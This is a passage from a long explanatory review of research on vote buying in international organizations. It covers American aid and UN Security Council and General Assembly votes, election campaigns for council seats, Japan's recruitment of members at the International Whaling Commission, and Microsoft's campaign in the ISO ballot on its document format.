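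The payments to allies don't fit the simplest model of vote buying, in which a buyer pays nothing to supporters because they would vote yes anyway. The United States may pay allies because it wants more than a bare majority. Dreher and colleagues cite research finding that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by six to ten percentage points. If the goal is unanimity, the United States has reason to pay even a reliable supporter that might otherwise abstain. Dreher and colleagues also checked whether the money went mainly to countries in the middle, neither close allies nor firm opponents, as it would if the United States were paying only for undecided votes. The results were much the same as before. Some of the aid to allies could equally be a reward for loyalty.

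### The 2026 test

Foncillas, Kersting and Kilby (2026), in *Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid*, argue that the hypothesis leaves out Congress. A president needs Congress to approve American aid but can press for a World Bank loan without its approval. Under divided government, when the other party controls at least one chamber, a president may therefore turn to the World Bank because direct aid is hard to get, and not only because it would look bad.

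They combine the two ideas into a narrower prediction, that allies voting with the United States receive extra American aid only when the president's party controls both chambers of Congress. They predict that less friendly countries voting with it receive extra World Bank loans only when government is divided. Otherwise, they expect the United States to use the World Bank rarely, because it has to win over other shareholders each time and regular interference would damage the bank's reputation for independence.

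Using the same period as the earlier study, they find roughly that pattern:

| Extra money for members that always voted with the United States | All years | One party in control | Divided government |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aid | 33% | 62% | 3% |
| World Bank lending | 49% | 6% | 67% |

The 3 percent and 6 percent are statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Foncillas and colleagues also separate countries by how close they were to the United States, the extra aid goes to allies and the extra loans go to the others, as they predicted. They don't dispute that the United States uses the World Bank for "dirty work", but they find good evidence of it only in years of divided government. They leave out the IMF, whose loans are larger, rarer and mostly for countries in crisis. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland had found weak evidence that divided government affects IMF lending, but it disappeared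 when they added control variables.

The new result relies largely on the same votes and the same aid, so it is not independent confirmation. It also splits a small number of cases into fine groups. In the sample for American aid, members sided with the United States all year in only 161 cases. Nine of those come from 2003 to 2006, the only stretch in the period when Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. That is too little evidence to say much about whether the two parties behave differently.

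Foncillas and colleagues also come closer than earlier studies to testing whether money changes votes. If divided government keeps presidents from rewarding allies, more allies should vote against the United States. Between 1946 and 2024, council members cast about thirteen more votes a year against the American position under divided government, about ten of them by elected members. American allies were among those that defected more often. The difference remains after controlling for the number of votes held, the Cold War and the president's party. The evidence is still indirect, since a president at odds with Congress may also be a less persuasive diplomat or bring different questions to the council.

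In July 2026 the three researchers discussed what this might mean for the Trump administration in a Duck of Minerva blog post, *Divided Government and Multilateral Assistance*. Republicans had controlled the White House and both chambers since January 2025, and the administration had closed USAID, the main American aid agency, with little resistance from Congress. The researchers suggested that Democratic gains in the November midterm elections could push the administration back toward the World Bank and IMF, unless its dislike of such bodies proved stronger. They also expected presidents to hide such deals less, because in a polarized country a president's own supporters are likely to excuse a deal that would once have caused a scandal.

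Nearly all of this evidence concerns the United States. China has no opposition party that could block its aid or embarrass its leaders over it, and Foncillas and colleagues expect it to have less need for indirect influence through the lenders it leads. Someone who looks for Chinese vote buying only in loans from international banks could therefore miss money that China sends directly to other governments.

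## Aid and voting in the General Assembly and UN elections

The United States has openly tied aid to General Assembly votes since the 1980s, and candidates for council seats and UN posts court Assembly members with money. Donors would seem to have little reason to pay for Assembly votes, since all 193 members vote often, one vote rarely affects the result, and most resolutions bind nobody. A government on the Security Council, by contrast, holds a scarce vote for two years.

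### The American voting record law

In the UN's first decades the United States could usually count on a friendly majority in the Assembly. By the mid-1970s it often stood nearly alone, and developing countries, organized as the Group of 77, were taking control of the agenda. In the 1980s Congress required the State Department, as President Ronald Reagan had proposed, to report every year on how members voted on questions important to American interests. The law also required USAID to use those records as a criterion in distributing aid. In 2011 Congress discussed another bill, which would have reserved aid for countries that supported the United States in Assembly votes (Chiou, Hug and Høyland 2020, *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly*).

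In a 2015 study, the political scientists David Carter and Randall Stone examined these "important" votes using data on 136 aid recipients and the aid they received from 1985 to 2001. Almost a quarter of the votes concerned human rights, and more than 15 percent concerned Israel and the Palestinians. The United States voted no on about three quarters of them, usually in a small minority. Democracies sided with it 41 percent of the time, and other countries 29 percent.

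Carter and Stone argue that democracies in the developing world side with the United States because its threats and promises are more believable when aimed at democracies. They argue that these democracies like American positions less than other governments do, so a shared outlook does not explain their support.

### Why a plain correlation misleads

As with the Security Council, aid records alone can't show that money bought votes, because Washington gives more to its friends anyway. Successful threats to cut aid don't appear in these records either, because the country votes as Washington wishes and keeps its aid. When a country defies a threat, we can't tell from its vote whether it strongly opposes the American position or only doubts that Washington will act.

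Chiou and colleagues summarize a 2018 study by Woo and Chung, who found that after the Cold War American aid tended to rise for countries whose voting was drifting away from the United States. If the United States was trying to win these countries back, a simple comparison of aid and votes could link more aid to less agreement, even if the aid partly worked.

### A game of votes and rewards

Carter and Stone model each important vote as a game with two moves. First, the aid recipient votes with or against the United States. The United States can then cut the recipient's aid sharply after a vote against it, raise aid sharply after a vote with it, or leave aid unchanged in either case. The recipient has some idea of how likely each response is and takes this into account when it votes.

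Suppose a government would give up as much as $1 million in aid to avoid the anger at home that voting with the United States would cause, and that an aid cut would take away $10 million. If Washington cuts aid after 6 percent of hostile votes, a hostile vote loses the government $600,000 on average, so it votes against the United States. If Washington cuts aid after 16 percent of hostile votes, the average loss is $1.6 million, so the government votes with the United States. Two governments with the same views and the same aid can therefore vote differently because one faces a more credible threat.

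Carter and Stone estimate the game backward from the last move. They first calculate how likely the United States is to punish or reward each kind of country. This calculation accounts for the country's political system, income, trade and alliances, whether its government leans left or right, and whether the United States voted yes or no. They then use these probabilities to separate what a government wants from how it responds to pressure.

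Governments rarely announce that they are punishing a vote, so Carter and Stone inferred punishment from the amounts paid. They predicted each country's yearly aid from the amount the United States had committed, the previous year's payments and the country's usual level of aid. They counted a payment well below the prediction as punishment if the country had voted against the United States, and a payment well above the prediction as a reward if the country had voted with the United States. By this measure, the United States punished 4.6 percent of votes against it and rewarded 7 percent of votes in its favor.

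Responses to democracies were much more common. The table shows Carter and Stone's estimates for resolutions that the United States opposed, with their percentage differences converted into probabilities.

| Recipient's government | Chance of punishment after voting against the US | Chance of reward after voting with the US | Chance of voting with the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly autocratic | 2.8% | 3.2% | 7% |
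| Mixed | 4.7% | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| Democratic | 7.8% | 13.7% | 10% |

Democracies are twice as likely as mixed governments to receive a reward on these votes, yet slightly less likely to side with the United States. Carter and Stone take this as a sign that democracies dislike the American position more. When the United States votes yes, most of the Assembly usually votes with it, and it punishes dissenters more often. A democracy that votes against it in these cases faces a 16 percent chance of an aid cut, and democracies vote with it more than 99 percent of the time.

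Carter and Stone argue that American politics makes it easier for the United States to reward democracies than autocracies for their votes. The United States usually aids an autocracy for a strategic purpose, such as a military base or regional stability. Cutting that aid could endanger a government it needs, and increasing it as a reward would annoy Congress. Aid to democracies is more popular and less tied to a particular strategic purpose, so a president can adjust it more freely. The political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had predicted the opposite, reasoning that autocrats sell their policies more cheaply because they need to please fewer people at home. Carter and Stone found evidence against that prediction but did not directly test their own explanation.

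The evidence that democracies' underlying preferences are more hostile is also rather weak. The estimate points that way but is not statistically significant, and strongly autocratic governments are the least likely to back the United States on resolutions it opposes. The finding about credibility has stronger support. When Carter and Stone removed the expected punishments and rewards from the model, it predicted democracies' votes significantly worse.

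They also describe Pakistan, which was a democracy for eleven of the years they studied and an autocracy for seven. By their measure, the United States punished it six times and rewarded it three times in the democratic years, but did either only once in the autocratic years. This fits their theory. But in 1990 the United States suspended most of its aid to Pakistan over the country's nuclear program, so an aid cut in the years after that could easily look like punishment for a vote.

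### Buying legitimacy

The important resolutions that the United States supported generally passed by large margins, and the ones it opposed almost always passed too. Carter and Stone conclude that the United States was paying to look less isolated and to gain legitimacy for its policies, not to change results.

A government that buys votes to avoid losing by 150 to 2 may value every extra supporter, even if those votes don't change the outcome.

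The finding therefore shows that aid can affect votes when the outcome is already settled, but it is weaker evidence about close votes. A government might ask for much more when its vote could decide something, such as who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, and a donor might be willing to pay more.

Even on these low-stakes votes, American money had limited influence. After the Cold War, the United States was more than seven times as likely to punish a poor country for voting against it as a middle-income one. The poorest countries still resisted the United States most, apparently because they cared about the issues. Countries that traded heavily with the United States also voted against it more often. Carter and Stone think these trading partners shared many American views but knew that punishing them would be expensive for Washington.

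During the Cold War, an alliance with the United States cut a country's risk of losing aid for a hostile vote by more than two thirds. Afterwards, allies were slightly more likely than other countries to lose aid for such a vote.

Carter and Stone also raise a problem for other research, including work on the Security Council. Researchers often treat Assembly votes as a measure of what governments really want. Dreher, Lang and colleagues used them to decide which council members had been close to Washington before they joined. If aid influences Assembly votes, the United States may already have been paying some of those friendly countries.

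### Which aid works, and whose

In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008) compared different forms of American aid with the votes of 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. They found strong evidence that the aid bought agreement with the United States. Most of the effect came from general budget support, which goes straight into the recipient's treasury, and from untied grants, which the recipient doesn't have to spend on the donor's goods. This makes sense if the donor is buying a government's vote, because cash is worth more to a government than a project the donor runs with its own staff and contractors.

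The same analysis showed no comparable pattern for the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies. Those countries may not have tried to buy votes, or may have tried without success. Findings about American aid may therefore not apply to other donors.

The evidence on China is mixed. *Identifying Mutual Interests* (Heidland, Michael and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on what donors gain from aid, cites a 2022 study that found recipients of Chinese aid more likely to support China. It also cites a 2024 study that found no systematic voting alignment from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure finance abroad.

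### How far the American evidence holds up

Chiou and colleagues reanalyzed Carter and Stone's data using the same game, but allowed for unmeasured factors that affect both a country's vote and the American response. They found that almost none of the main results held up. Carter and Stone had assumed there were no such factors, which Chiou and colleagues think is unlikely. A quiet improvement in relations, for example, might make a government both friendlier in the Assembly and more likely to receive aid.

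They also changed how they calculated the uncertainty. The Assembly holds many important votes a year, but each country has only one aid figure for that year. Carter and Stone's 14,337 observations therefore repeat the same aid figures many times, which can make weak evidence look strong. Carter and Stone had partly anticipated this objection by rerunning their analysis with one randomly chosen vote per country per year, and their key results held.

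Most of the estimates in the new analysis were too uncertain to support any conclusion. Where there was a pattern, autocracies seemed more sensitive than democracies to punishment and reward. But Chiou and colleagues presented this as a preliminary conference paper and had not finished checking their estimation method. Their result is a good reason to doubt the finding about democracies, though it doesn't show that aid has no effect on votes, since estimates this uncertain are compatible with a large effect or none.

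A different criticism, from Chiou and colleagues, seems harder to answer. They rebuilt the aid data, extended it to 2014, and found that sharp rises in aid fairly often followed votes against the United States, and sharp cuts followed votes with it. Carter and Stone's definitions did not allow those cases to count as rewards or punishments. Some of the changes Carter and Stone did count may therefore have had nothing to do with votes. If payments varied randomly around the predicted amount, about 2.5 percent would fall below the range they treated as normal and another 2.5 percent above it. That is a sizable share of the 4.6 percent they counted as punishments and the 7 percent they counted as rewards.

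Newer work has not settled the question. Kamanga (2025), in *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*, studied 93 developing countries and found a statistically significant link between how closely a country voted with the United States and the aid that rich donors committed to it. The size and makeup of the country's delegation to the Assembly mattered too. But the analysis compares votes and aid directly, so it can't rule out that both reflect long-standing good relations.

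Heidland and colleagues are more confident. They describe voting in international organizations as one of the best-documented political returns on aid, and count Carter and Stone's study among the evidence. But they acknowledge that the most credible studies are of the Security Council, where seats rotate on a fixed schedule. The Assembly has no similar rotation, since every member always has a vote. A companion review, *What geopolitical returns does ODA bring?* (Bau and Dietrich, 2025), sets out the conditions under which donors can influence how recipients behave abroad. ODA is official development assistance, or government aid to poorer countries.

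American aid has probably changed some General Assembly votes, mostly on resolutions whose outcome was not in doubt. Researchers still disagree about which governments it influences and by how much.

### After the cuts to USAID

In early 2025 the American administration ended 83 percent of USAID's projects and stopped all development aid to some countries, such as Senegal, according to Heidland and colleagues. At about the same time, Britain announced it would cut its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income. The State Department, which compiles the voting record, took over what was left of USAID's work.

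Carter and Stone's model suggests how this might affect vote buying. A threat to cut aid only works if a country still has aid to lose and the cut depends on its vote. If friendly and unfriendly governments lose their aid alike, they may stop believing that a friendly vote will protect them. Rewards could become more powerful, though, because a government that has lost its health programs might do a lot to get them back. Such a deal would also be easier to arrange now that the same department handles both the voting record and the money.

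Heidland and colleagues' June 2025 review predates the first autumn session after the cuts, so it can't show whether votes changed. The cuts could eventually provide a better test than the older data, because they were sudden and much larger than ordinary yearly changes. Researchers could compare the votes of countries that lost nearly all their aid with those of countries that lost little, but they would have to account for the administration sparing some countries for political reasons.

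Washington can still apply pressure through its influence over IMF lending, which matters most to governments that can't pay their debts. Steinwand (2024), in *Shifting political influence?*, argues that countries owing more to China than to the West tend to vote more like China, but that a debt crisis pushes their votes back toward Western positions. The development economist Stefan Dercon (2026), in *Making aid work in the new geopolitical era*, argues that aid is becoming a geopolitical tool again after a period in which experts ran it as a neutral instrument of development, and he expects donors to become more openly political.

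### Campaigns for a council seat

The Assembly votes in public on resolutions but elects the non-permanent members of the Security Council by secret ballot. A donor running for a seat can't see who voted for it, and a government can promise its vote to one candidate and give it to another. This ought to make votes harder to buy, but candidates still try.

The Security Council's ten elected seats are divided among regional groups. Africa has three, Eastern Europe has one, and Asia and the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the group of Western European and other states have two each. A group often agrees on its candidates in advance, but even an unopposed candidate needs two thirds of the votes cast in the whole Assembly. Uzonyi (2025), in *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council*, reports that about 24 percent of elections have been contested.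 Sudan lost in 2000 even though the Organization of African Unity had endorsed it.

The Council research is about money going to countries that already have seats, whereas Uzonyi asks whether giving aid helps a country win one. Using data on donor countries from 1960 to 2022, he finds that those giving more aid were more likely to win election, after allowing for income, population and democracy. By his main estimate, doubling its aid would raise a donor's chance of election in an average year only from about 5.4 percent to 6.3 percent. Contributing peacekeeping troops, another way to earn goodwill, made no clear difference.

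Uzonyi suggests two reasons why aid might help. A generous country may look like a good international citizen, which could win votes even from governments that received none of its aid. Recipients may also feel that they owe the donor a favor. Only the second reason resembles vote buying. Aid given through international organizations, where a donor has less control over who benefits, if anything strengthened the result slightly, which suggests that reputation matters. The results for contested elections fit the second reason better, because candidates that gave more aid within their own regional group than their rivals did were more likely to win. In uncontested races, such aid made no clear difference.

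His data include every year a donor was eligible, whether or not it ran. Generous donors might therefore win more seats partly because they run more often.

Individual campaigns show how candidates use their aid. In 1998 the Netherlands handed out laminated cards showing how much it gave, focused its campaign on the countries it helped most, and won comfortably. Turkey began planning for the 2008 election soon after a new government took office in 2002, and its aid rose rapidly in the following years. It competed with Austria and Iceland for two seats and won one with 151 of 192 votes. Icelandic officials later told researchers that several governments had listed what Turkey had given them and asked whether Iceland could match it. Iceland's banks had just collapsed, and many ambassadors doubted that it could give more in future. The officials were explaining their own defeat, but their account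 is unusually specific about what voters asked for.

In *Do Countries Use Foreign Aid to Buy Geopolitical Influence?*, Reinsberg (2019) tested whether donor countries increased their aid during the same campaigns. He used newspaper reports to identify when up to 35 donors were campaigning between 1995 and 2016, and found no increase on average. The exceptions were countries with long-established aid agencies, which gave more directly to other governments, and countries with weaker public institutions or the most international ties, which gave more in earmarked contributions. Reinsberg's explanation is that earmarked money lets a donor choose who benefits without running the projects itself.

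The size of these increases is very uncertain. Reinsberg estimates that 25 years of experience in giving aid adds around $200,000 to a campaigning country's direct aid using one method, and around $50 million using another that tries to correct for unmeasured causes. Only the higher amount could pay for a serious campaign.

Reinsberg also found 15 press reports of explicit aid pledges made during campaigns, most of them to particular countries. Candidates also offered other benefits. Australia won Rwanda's support for its candidacy and backed Rwanda's application to join the Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British territories. While it was winning Bangladesh's support, Japan promised that its companies would invest $5.7 billion there. Sweden's foreign ministry warned in 2015 that cutting aid to pay for refugees at home would end Sweden's bid, because aid was its "most important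 trump card".

The two studies are compatible. A record of giving over many years may help a country win, while a sudden increase during the campaign adds little or is too small to detect. If so, secret ballots help donors that have already built up goodwill more than they help buyers who arrive shortly before the vote.

### The 2019 election at the Food and Agriculture Organization

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gives each member country one vote and elects its Director-General by secret ballot. In June 2019 China's candidate, Qu Dongyu, won in the first round with 108 of 191 votes. France's candidate received 71 and Georgia's 12.

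Press reports alleged that China had used debt relief to win support and had threatened some governments over trade. The best-known allegation concerns Cameroon. China cancelled about $78 million of its debt early in 2019, and Cameroon's candidate withdrew before the vote. The timing is suggestive, but China has often written off loans to African countries when no election was near, and candidates withdraw from UN races for many reasons. The reports do not establish that the two governments made a bargain.

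Even if the allegations are true, they may not explain the result. Qu won 12 votes more than the 96 he needed for a majority, so inducements would have had to change at least 13 votes to decide the first round. China also had ordinary advantages, including long-standing ties with many developing countries. Because the ballot was secret, no one can check which governments voted for him or why.

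## Recruiting new members before a vote

In a body that admits almost anyone, a buyer can bring in new voters, a tactic called membership packing. A buyer in the UN General Assembly, by contrast, has to work with the 193 governments already there. The best-documented case of packing among governments is the International Whaling Commission (IWC), and the best-documented case among companies is Microsoft's campaign in 2007 and 2008 to have its document format recognized as an international standard.

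### How the whaling commission votes

Fifteen whaling nations signed the International Whaling Commission's founding convention in 1946. The convention's stated purpose was to conserve whale stocks so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. Any state, even a landlocked one, can join for a modest fee. Each member has one vote, no member has a veto, and members vote openly. The commission settles ordinary questions by simple majority, but binding rules, such as catch limits and whale sanctuaries, need three quarters of the votes cast for and against.

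Opponents of whaling were the first to recruit new members to the International Whaling Commission. *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations* (Dippel 2015) recounts that membership was stable for years, then grew rapidly from 1976 to 1982 as new countries joined, mostly wealthy ones that did not hunt whales. Peter Scott, a founder of the World Wildlife Fund, had campaigned for them to join. According to his biographer, the fund's promise of $1 million for a panda reserve influenced China's decision to join. Michael Tillman, a former American commissioner, said it was "common knowledge" that conservation groups were reportedly paying some countries' dues and travel, and that Japan later copied the strategy.

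In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from 1986. The moratorium needed 24 of those 32 votes, so it passed with one to spare.

A state can escape a binding rule by filing a formal objection. Japan filed one but withdrew it after the United States threatened to cut Japan's fishing quota in American waters. Leaving the commission would have risked similar penalties, so Japan stayed and tried to win the vote.

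Between 1991 and 2006, membership of the International Whaling Commission grew from 40 to 70. By one count, 18 of the 29 countries that joined after 2000 supported whaling and 11 opposed it. Britain encouraged new members of the European Union to join the opponents, and landlocked Hungary and Slovakia did. Landlocked Mongolia and Mali joined Japan's side. Nicaragua joined just in time for an annual meeting, as Grist's *Japan accused of buying pro-whaling votes* noted.

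The recruits gave Japan's side its first majority in June 2006, at a meeting in St Kitts and Nevis. Japan lost the first votes by 30 to 32 and 30 to 33, reportedly before a few late members had registered or paid. The commission then adopted, by 33 votes to 32, a declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary". Cambodia and the Marshall Islands had joined that year, and both voted with Japan on every proposal, according to Dippel's records. If either had stayed away, the declaration would have failed on a tied vote.

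The declaration was not binding, but an anti-whaling coalition called it a historic change in a statement published by Scoop, *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*. Dippel notes that the press described it as a propaganda coup.

### Did Japanese aid follow the votes?

Japan denied buying votes. Its delegate Masayuki Komatsu pointed out in 2001 that Japan gave aid to more than 150 countries, including firm opponents of whaling such as Brazil and Argentina, which received far more than the Caribbean islands.

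That is a fair reply to anyone who only compares which countries receive aid. Miller and Dolsak (2007) compared the whaling votes of 26 developing countries from 1999 to 2004 with the aid Japan gave them, allowing for their needs and their economic ties to Japan. Jonathan Strand and John Tuman studied Latin America and the Caribbean in a 2009 draft. Dippel reran both analyses and found that neither result held when he compared each country only with itself over time. Both studies also looked only at Japanese aid, so they could not rule out that every donor was giving more aid to the same countries.

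Dippel's own study compares donors to separate vote buying from other reasons aid might rise. Since 1982 Japan has supported whaling while the United States, Britain and France have opposed it, and many poorer countries have joined or changed sides. If a country receives more aid because it is becoming more open to the world, the increase should come from all four donors. If Japan is paying for votes, Japanese aid should rise when a country joins Japan's side, and the other donors' aid should not.

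Dippel combined votes from 1991 to 2006 with aid to 148 developing countries from 1982 onward. He counted a country in Japan's bloc in any year when it sided with Japan on more than three quarters of the proposals. Most members were easy to classify because they voted with Japan either almost always or almost never. In the years a country was in the bloc, it received about $11 more Japanese aid per inhabitant, compared with an average of $7 across all recipients. The estimate changed little when he controlled for population, income, trade and voting in the General Assembly.

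The timing of the aid is more informative. The table shows how much yearly aid per inhabitant differed from its earlier level around the year a country joined Japan's bloc.

| Year | Japanese aid | American, British and French aid (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before | −$4 | −$7 |
| Three years before | $0 | −$9 |
| Two years before | $0 | −$12 |
| One year before | $0 | −$12 |
| Year of joining | +$6 | −$12 |
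| One year after | +$9 | −$14 |
| Two years after | +$18 | −$18 |
| Three or more years after | +$18 | −$19 |

Japanese aid rose only after a country had joined and then stayed higher, which suggests that Japan paid countries once they had joined. The other three donors had been cutting their aid for several years beforehand, and once Dippel accounted for that trend, he could no longer detect a separate punishment for joining. Countries that were losing Western aid seem to have been the most likely to side with Japan. The data can't show whether Japan or these countries made the first approach.

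The sums were small. Grenada has a little over 100,000 people, so $18 per inhabitant comes to roughly $2 million a year.

Five Caribbean islands account for most of the Japanese result, so the study is better evidence about very small states than about poor countries in general. When Dippel measured aid in percentage terms, the increase was less consistent. Many countries also joined in the last three years for which he had votes, so there are few later years to compare. As with the Security Council research, the pattern can't show how any government would have voted without the money.

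Calling the buyer "Japan" may also be too broad. Sustainable Security's *The Complex Drivers of Japanese Whaling Policy* (2017) describes a powerful whaling lobby within the fisheries ministry and cites studies suggesting that the ministry was the main beneficiary of aggressive aid spending. If so, the campaign may have served the ministry's budget more than any national strategy.

### The islands' own reasons

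A government could side with Japan on the merits. In 1991 the IWC's own Scientific Committee advised that hunters could take 2,000 minke whales a year without endangering the population. The commission kept the ban anyway, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 because he thought the commission was treating the scientists' recommendations with contempt. Several Caribbean countries hunted small whales themselves and worried that stricter rules would extend to their fisheries. Japan told African governments that banning hunting out of sympathy for animals, even when the stocks could support it, would set a bad precedent for ivory and other wildlife.

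Edwin Snagg, the commissioner for St Vincent and the Grenadines, resented the assumption that a small country "can easily be bought". But Lester Bird, the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, saw no reason not to support Japan in return for assistance as long as the whales were not endangered, and added, "I'm not going to be a hypocrite." Atherton Martin, a former fisheries minister of Dominica, said Japan made it clear that it would reconsider its aid to countries that voted against it.

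Bird's account seems the most plausible for many of these governments. They probably didn't mind whaling much, and they got something in return for voting in favor of it. Such votes are cheap to buy, and a government can sell one without abandoning a conviction.

It is hard to say from the same facts which side captured the commission. To the Japanese government, it looked as though rich countries with no whalers had taken over a whaling body and ignored its scientists. The convention mentions both conservation and the whaling industry, so each side could accuse the other of abandoning the convention's purpose.

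### What the three-quarters rule prevented

Japan's side could pass a declaration in 2006, but it needed 49 of the 65 votes to lift the moratorium and had 33. (Dippel gives the threshold as two thirds, but the convention requires three quarters.)

Recruiting is a poor way to close a gap like that. Converting an opponent adds a vote for the proposal and removes one against it. Recruiting a supporter also adds a vote for it, but raises the total, so the number needed goes up too. In the model in Dippel's appendix, if a proposal needs a share *k* of the votes, a recruit is worth 1 − *k* of a convert, which is a half under simple majority and a quarter under a three-quarters rule. Starting from 33 to 32, Japan needed 16 converts or 63 recruits to reach three-quarters, and 63 recruits would have nearly doubled the commission's membership.

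Recruiting members to block a proposal is much easier than recruiting them to pass one, because under a three-quarters rule one new opponent cancels out three new supporters. South American countries have proposed a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic at almost every meeting for more than two decades. In 2018 the vote was 39 to 25 with three abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service for environmental talks. In 2024 it was 40 to 14, again with three abstentions, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*. Supporters had 74 percent of the votes for or against, and the sanctuary would have passed if one opponent had been absent.

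The rule therefore stopped a majority built by recruiting from lifting the ban, and also let a minority that included recruits block the sanctuary. It favors whatever the members adopted first. The ban was in place when Japan began recruiting, but if whaling had still been legal, the rule would have helped Japan keep it legal.

### Paying the dues

A member that falls behind on its dues loses its vote, but someone else can restore it by paying them. In 2005 anti-whaling campaigners approached Lord Ashcroft, a British businessman with influence in Belize, who found that the country's £10,000 subscription to the International Whaling Commission had lapsed and reportedly paid it. Belize had previously voted with Japan on every proposal, but in 2006 it did so on only 17 percent.

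In June 2010 the *Sunday Times* reported that its undercover reporters, posing as agents of a wealthy conservationist, had talked to officials from several small states about changing their votes. One official described receiving cash from the Japanese side to cover his country's membership fee. Japan denied paying for votes. The report appeared days before a meeting in Morocco where nearly three years of talks on a compromise collapsed, according to the Taipei Times (2010).

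In 2011 the commission adopted a British proposal requiring members to pay their dues by bank transfer from a government account. The rule stopped delegates from paying with someone else's cash, and it would have stopped a benefactor from paying Belize's bill directly. A donor can still send the money to the treasury first, which is harder to hide from the country's own auditors but breaks no rule. The rule's effect on votes is unknown, partly because members had largely stopped forcing contested votes after 2006.

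Strict payment rules also exclude members that cannot afford to pay. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) reported that at the 2024 meeting Antigua and Barbuda argued against tying voting rights to financial contributions, because the link kept developing countries out of negotiations. Delegates agreed to encourage payment plans for members in arrears.

### Japan leaves

At the 2018 meeting Japan proposed resuming commercial whaling and letting the commission change its binding rules by simple majority. The members rejected the proposal and, by 40 votes to 27, adopted a declaration that the commission's purpose was to conserve whales. Japan announced in December 2018 that it was leaving, and in July 2019 it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

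After two decades of recruiting members, Japan got a limited hunt by leaving the commission. Its exit ended its attempts to win votes there, but the dispute continued. Opposition to the sanctuary fell from 25 votes in 2018 to 14 in 2024, and only one of the eleven lost votes was Japan's. Some of its allies may have lost interest without it, though others may just have been absent or behind on their dues.

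Antigua and Barbuda proposed a return to commercial whaling in 2024, then withdrew the proposal. A campaigner quoted in *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in Peru* (Hürriyet Daily News) took this as proof that Japan still influences the commission from outside. The same meeting condemned a report of influence and intimidation against Benin. In 2026 Antigua and Barbuda tried again, with Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo as co-sponsors. Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew that resolution on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026). Seven years after Japan left, these governments were still taking its side, either because they had always believed in the cause or because Japanese aid still matters to them. Their votes don't show which.

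### Microsoft and the ballot on a document format

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write information technology standards through a joint committee. Each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body. Some of those bodies are government agencies, and others are private associations whose members include companies.

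In 2007 the committee voted on Office Open XML (OOXML), the format in which Microsoft Office saves its documents. A rival format, OpenDocument, was already an ISO standard, and some governments had begun to require open standards for their records, so Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to want the same status for OOXML. IBM and other supporters of OpenDocument lobbied against approval.

For approval, two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members had to be in favor, and no more than a quarter of all national votes could be against. Abstentions did not count. Participating members have a duty to vote and attend meetings, while observers' votes count only toward the second requirement. A national body could change from observer to participant on request, even while a ballot was open.

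Eleven countries, including Cyprus, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta and Pakistan, became participating members in the months before the ISO ballot on Office Open XML closed on September 2, 2007. Nine of them voted yes, Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. The format still failed both tests for approval. It needed two-thirds of the participating members' votes and won 17 of 32, or 53 percent. No more than a quarter of all national votes could be against it, and 18 of 69 were, or 26 percent. Without the eleven new participating members, it would have won 8 of 22 participating votes.

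National committees were packed too. In Sweden any company could join the committee for about 17,000 kronor, then roughly $2,500, and vote immediately. More than twenty did so shortly before the meeting in August 2007, most of them Microsoft business partners, and the committee voted yes, 25 to 6. It then emerged that a Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support if they joined and voted yes. Microsoft called the offer a mistake and said it had withdrawn it. The Swedish institute annulled the vote, officially because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained because there was no time to vote again.

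Twenty memberships at that price cost about $50,000. Obtaining a national vote this way is far cheaper than buying one with aid, and it doesn't require any government's agreement.

The sponsors revised the text, and delegates met in Geneva in February 2008 for five days to consider more than a thousand proposed changes. They approved most of them in a single written ballot without discussion. National bodies then had a month to change their votes. Britain, Japan and South Korea were among those that switched to yes, and the format passed with 24 of the 32 votes from participating members in favor and 10 of 71 national votes against.

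The members that joined late did not decide this result. By then eight of them were in favor, Ecuador and Venezuela were against and Turkey abstained. Without them the format would still have passed, with 16 of 22 votes from participating members, or 73 percent. The more relevant question is how countries such as Norway came to change sides. Norway's standards body voted yes although most of its expert committee was opposed, and 13 of the committee's 23 members later resigned.

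Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, mainly over how the Geneva meeting had worked. In August 2008 the management boards of ISO and IEC rejected the appeals, and ISO published the standard that November.

The newcomers also did damage by not voting. Many of those who had joined the subcommittee on document formats ignored its other work, and ballots on unrelated standards failed because too few participating members replied. Martin Bryan, who led one of the subcommittee's working groups, complained in late 2007 that about two thirds of the new members were neglecting their duty to vote.

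Current ISO rules allow the organization to demote a participating member that is persistently inactive or misses more than a fifth of a committee's ballots in a year. This keeps inactive recruits from paralyzing a committee for long. The rule would not have stopped anyone from upgrading to participating membership in the summer of 2007, voting once and accepting demotion later.

### What makes packing possible

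In both cases, newcomers could join without the existing members' consent, joining cost far less than the vote was worth to the recruiter, and newcomers could vote on the matter for which they had been recruited. Changing any of these three conditions makes packing harder. The UN admits a new state only if the Security Council recommends it and two thirds of the General Assembly agree, so nobody can fill the Assembly with recruits before a resolution. Raising dues helps less, because the recruiter can pay them and the increase falls hardest on the poor members that equal voting is supposed to protect.

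A waiting period looks more promising. If new members could not vote for two years, the votes of Cambodia and the Marshall Islands could not have decided the 2006 declaration, and Microsoft's partners in Sweden could not have voted in the ballot. A patient buyer like Japan could still have waited out the two years, but it would have been paying for votes on proposals not yet written, and its opponents would have had the same two years to recruit members.

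## Cash for delegates in sports federations

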